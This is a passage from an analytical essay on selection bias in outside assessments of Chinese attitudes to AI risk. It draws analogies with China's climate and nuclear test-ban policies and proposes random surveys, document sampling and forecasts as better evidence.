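An outsider can also be misled by the loudest opponents of a policy. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) compares AI risk with climate change, on which Beijing resisted binding commitments for years. Some influential Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back China's growth, and President Hu Jintao said in 2007 that economic development was the top priority for developing countries. Yet China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan in 2011, and the talk of a conspiracy stopped, perhaps partly because of censorship.

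Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s, when twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that the changing climate already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Officials could treat this as a domestic problem, whereas they had seen much of the earlier pressure as a foreign demand. By analogy, a Chinese government study of how AI might escape control in China would be better evidence of a coming change in policy than another joint statement. Gao Wen's remark that "development is paramount" would not rule out such a change.

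The analogy is weaker on economic incentives. Clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gave its factories something to export. Chan argues that energy security alone can't explain the clean energy policy, since China has plenty of coal. But slowing frontier AI would bring no similar industrial benefit.

### The pessimists' sample

People who think China will never accept limits on AI also select their sources, often quoting nationalist newspapers. The same formula applies, with a *k* below 1. Suppose that 60 per cent of Chinese experts are worried about catastrophic AI risk, but a newspaper editor is five times as likely to quote an unworried one. Only 23 per cent of the experts quoted will be worried.

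Such newspapers would print much of the same material whatever the state thought about AI risk. The Global Times would have attacked Dario Amodei's chip restrictions even if Beijing had been privately drafting its own plan to pace AI development, so its editorial is rather weak evidence that China dismisses the danger.

Military texts need the same care. Officers have a duty to plan for war, so the PLA Daily would publish articles about winning wars with AI even if China's leaders intended to negotiate limits. The weapons laboratories likewise pressed for more nuclear tests while the diplomats prepared to sign. Officers' articles show which capabilities the PLA wants, but pessimists who treat them as a forecast of national policy make the same mistake as optimists who treat Xue Lan as a spokesman for the Politburo.

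Pessimists do have some stronger evidence. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state, so its rejection of a slowdown counts for more than professors' speeches at Tsinghua. But the ministry was responding to a plan that would have harmed China, and governments publicly reject such plans whatever they think of the underlying idea. The government's targets for the use of AI are better evidence. Ministries must spend money to meet them and local officials depend on them for promotion, so a government that seriously intended to slow down would be unlikely to set them so high. But the targets concern the spread of existing AI, and a country could meet them while restricting the most dangerous new models.

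The test ban should also make pessimists cautious about the common argument that the people who build a technology will always defeat those who want to restrain it. China's weapons scientists had a strong case, powerful friends and decades of prestige, but they lost to a ministry worried about China's reputation. AI developers won't necessarily lose too, because China had already conducted more than 40 nuclear tests by then and may have learned most of what it needed, whereas its AI companies still believe they are behind.

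### What would a better sample look like?

A better sample would start with a list of the target population compiled for a purpose unrelated to AI risk. In Sverdlovsk, Guillemin learned more from a list of victims than dozens of American experts had learned from a chosen delegation. For Chinese AI researchers, the list could combine authors at international and Chinese-language conferences with technical staff at the main companies. Survey researchers could then draw names at random from each group separately, so that the sample included enough company engineers even if the list had only a few hundred of them and thousands of academics.

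The questions should be anonymous, in Chinese, and specific about what the AI can do and by what date. If all 400 people in a random sample replied, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. In practice most would not reply, which would reintroduce selection bias, though it would probably be milder. If 40 per cent of respondents were worried, and worried people were one and a half times as likely to respond, the true share would be 31 per cent. That is a much smaller error than a *k* of 20 would cause. Indirect questions, such as the list experiment, could reduce the pressure to give an approved answer. Respondents could also estimate how many of their colleagues are worried, which is safer than describing their own views.

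If organisers put the same questions to the dialogue participants, they could estimate *k* for the first time by dividing the odds of worry among participants by the odds in the random sample. If 90 per cent of participants and 30 per cent of the random sample were worried, *k* would be about 21. Readers could then adjust for the difference between the two groups.

Organisers could also improve the dialogues with little effort. They could publish how many people declined an invitation and from what kinds of institution, without naming anyone. They could reserve some seats for researchers chosen at random from a list of qualified people, and ask each regular participant to nominate a respected colleague who disagrees with them. The sceptics' reasons would be useful to foreigners who have heard Yao's arguments many times.

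No survey can reach a random sample of Politburo members or serving generals, so outsiders have to sample documents instead, and should set the rules before reading them. A researcher could take everything that a ministry or newspaper published over two years, including the texts that never mention AI risk, and count how often the subject appears and what officials propose to do about it. Takagi did something similar with the PLA Daily. The same researcher should apply the same definitions to texts that appeal to optimists and texts that appeal to pessimists, preferably without knowing which institution published each one.

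Forecasts would be the most direct test of whether the participants understand their own government. At each meeting they could privately give probabilities for official actions over the next year, such as a legal threshold for releasing models or a cut in an adoption target. Western specialists and a few pessimists could answer the same questions, and after some years the organisers would know who had judged best. Chinese participants might refuse, since a forecast about the Party's decisions can look like a leak. But they could answer anonymously, and the organisers would need to publish only the scores.
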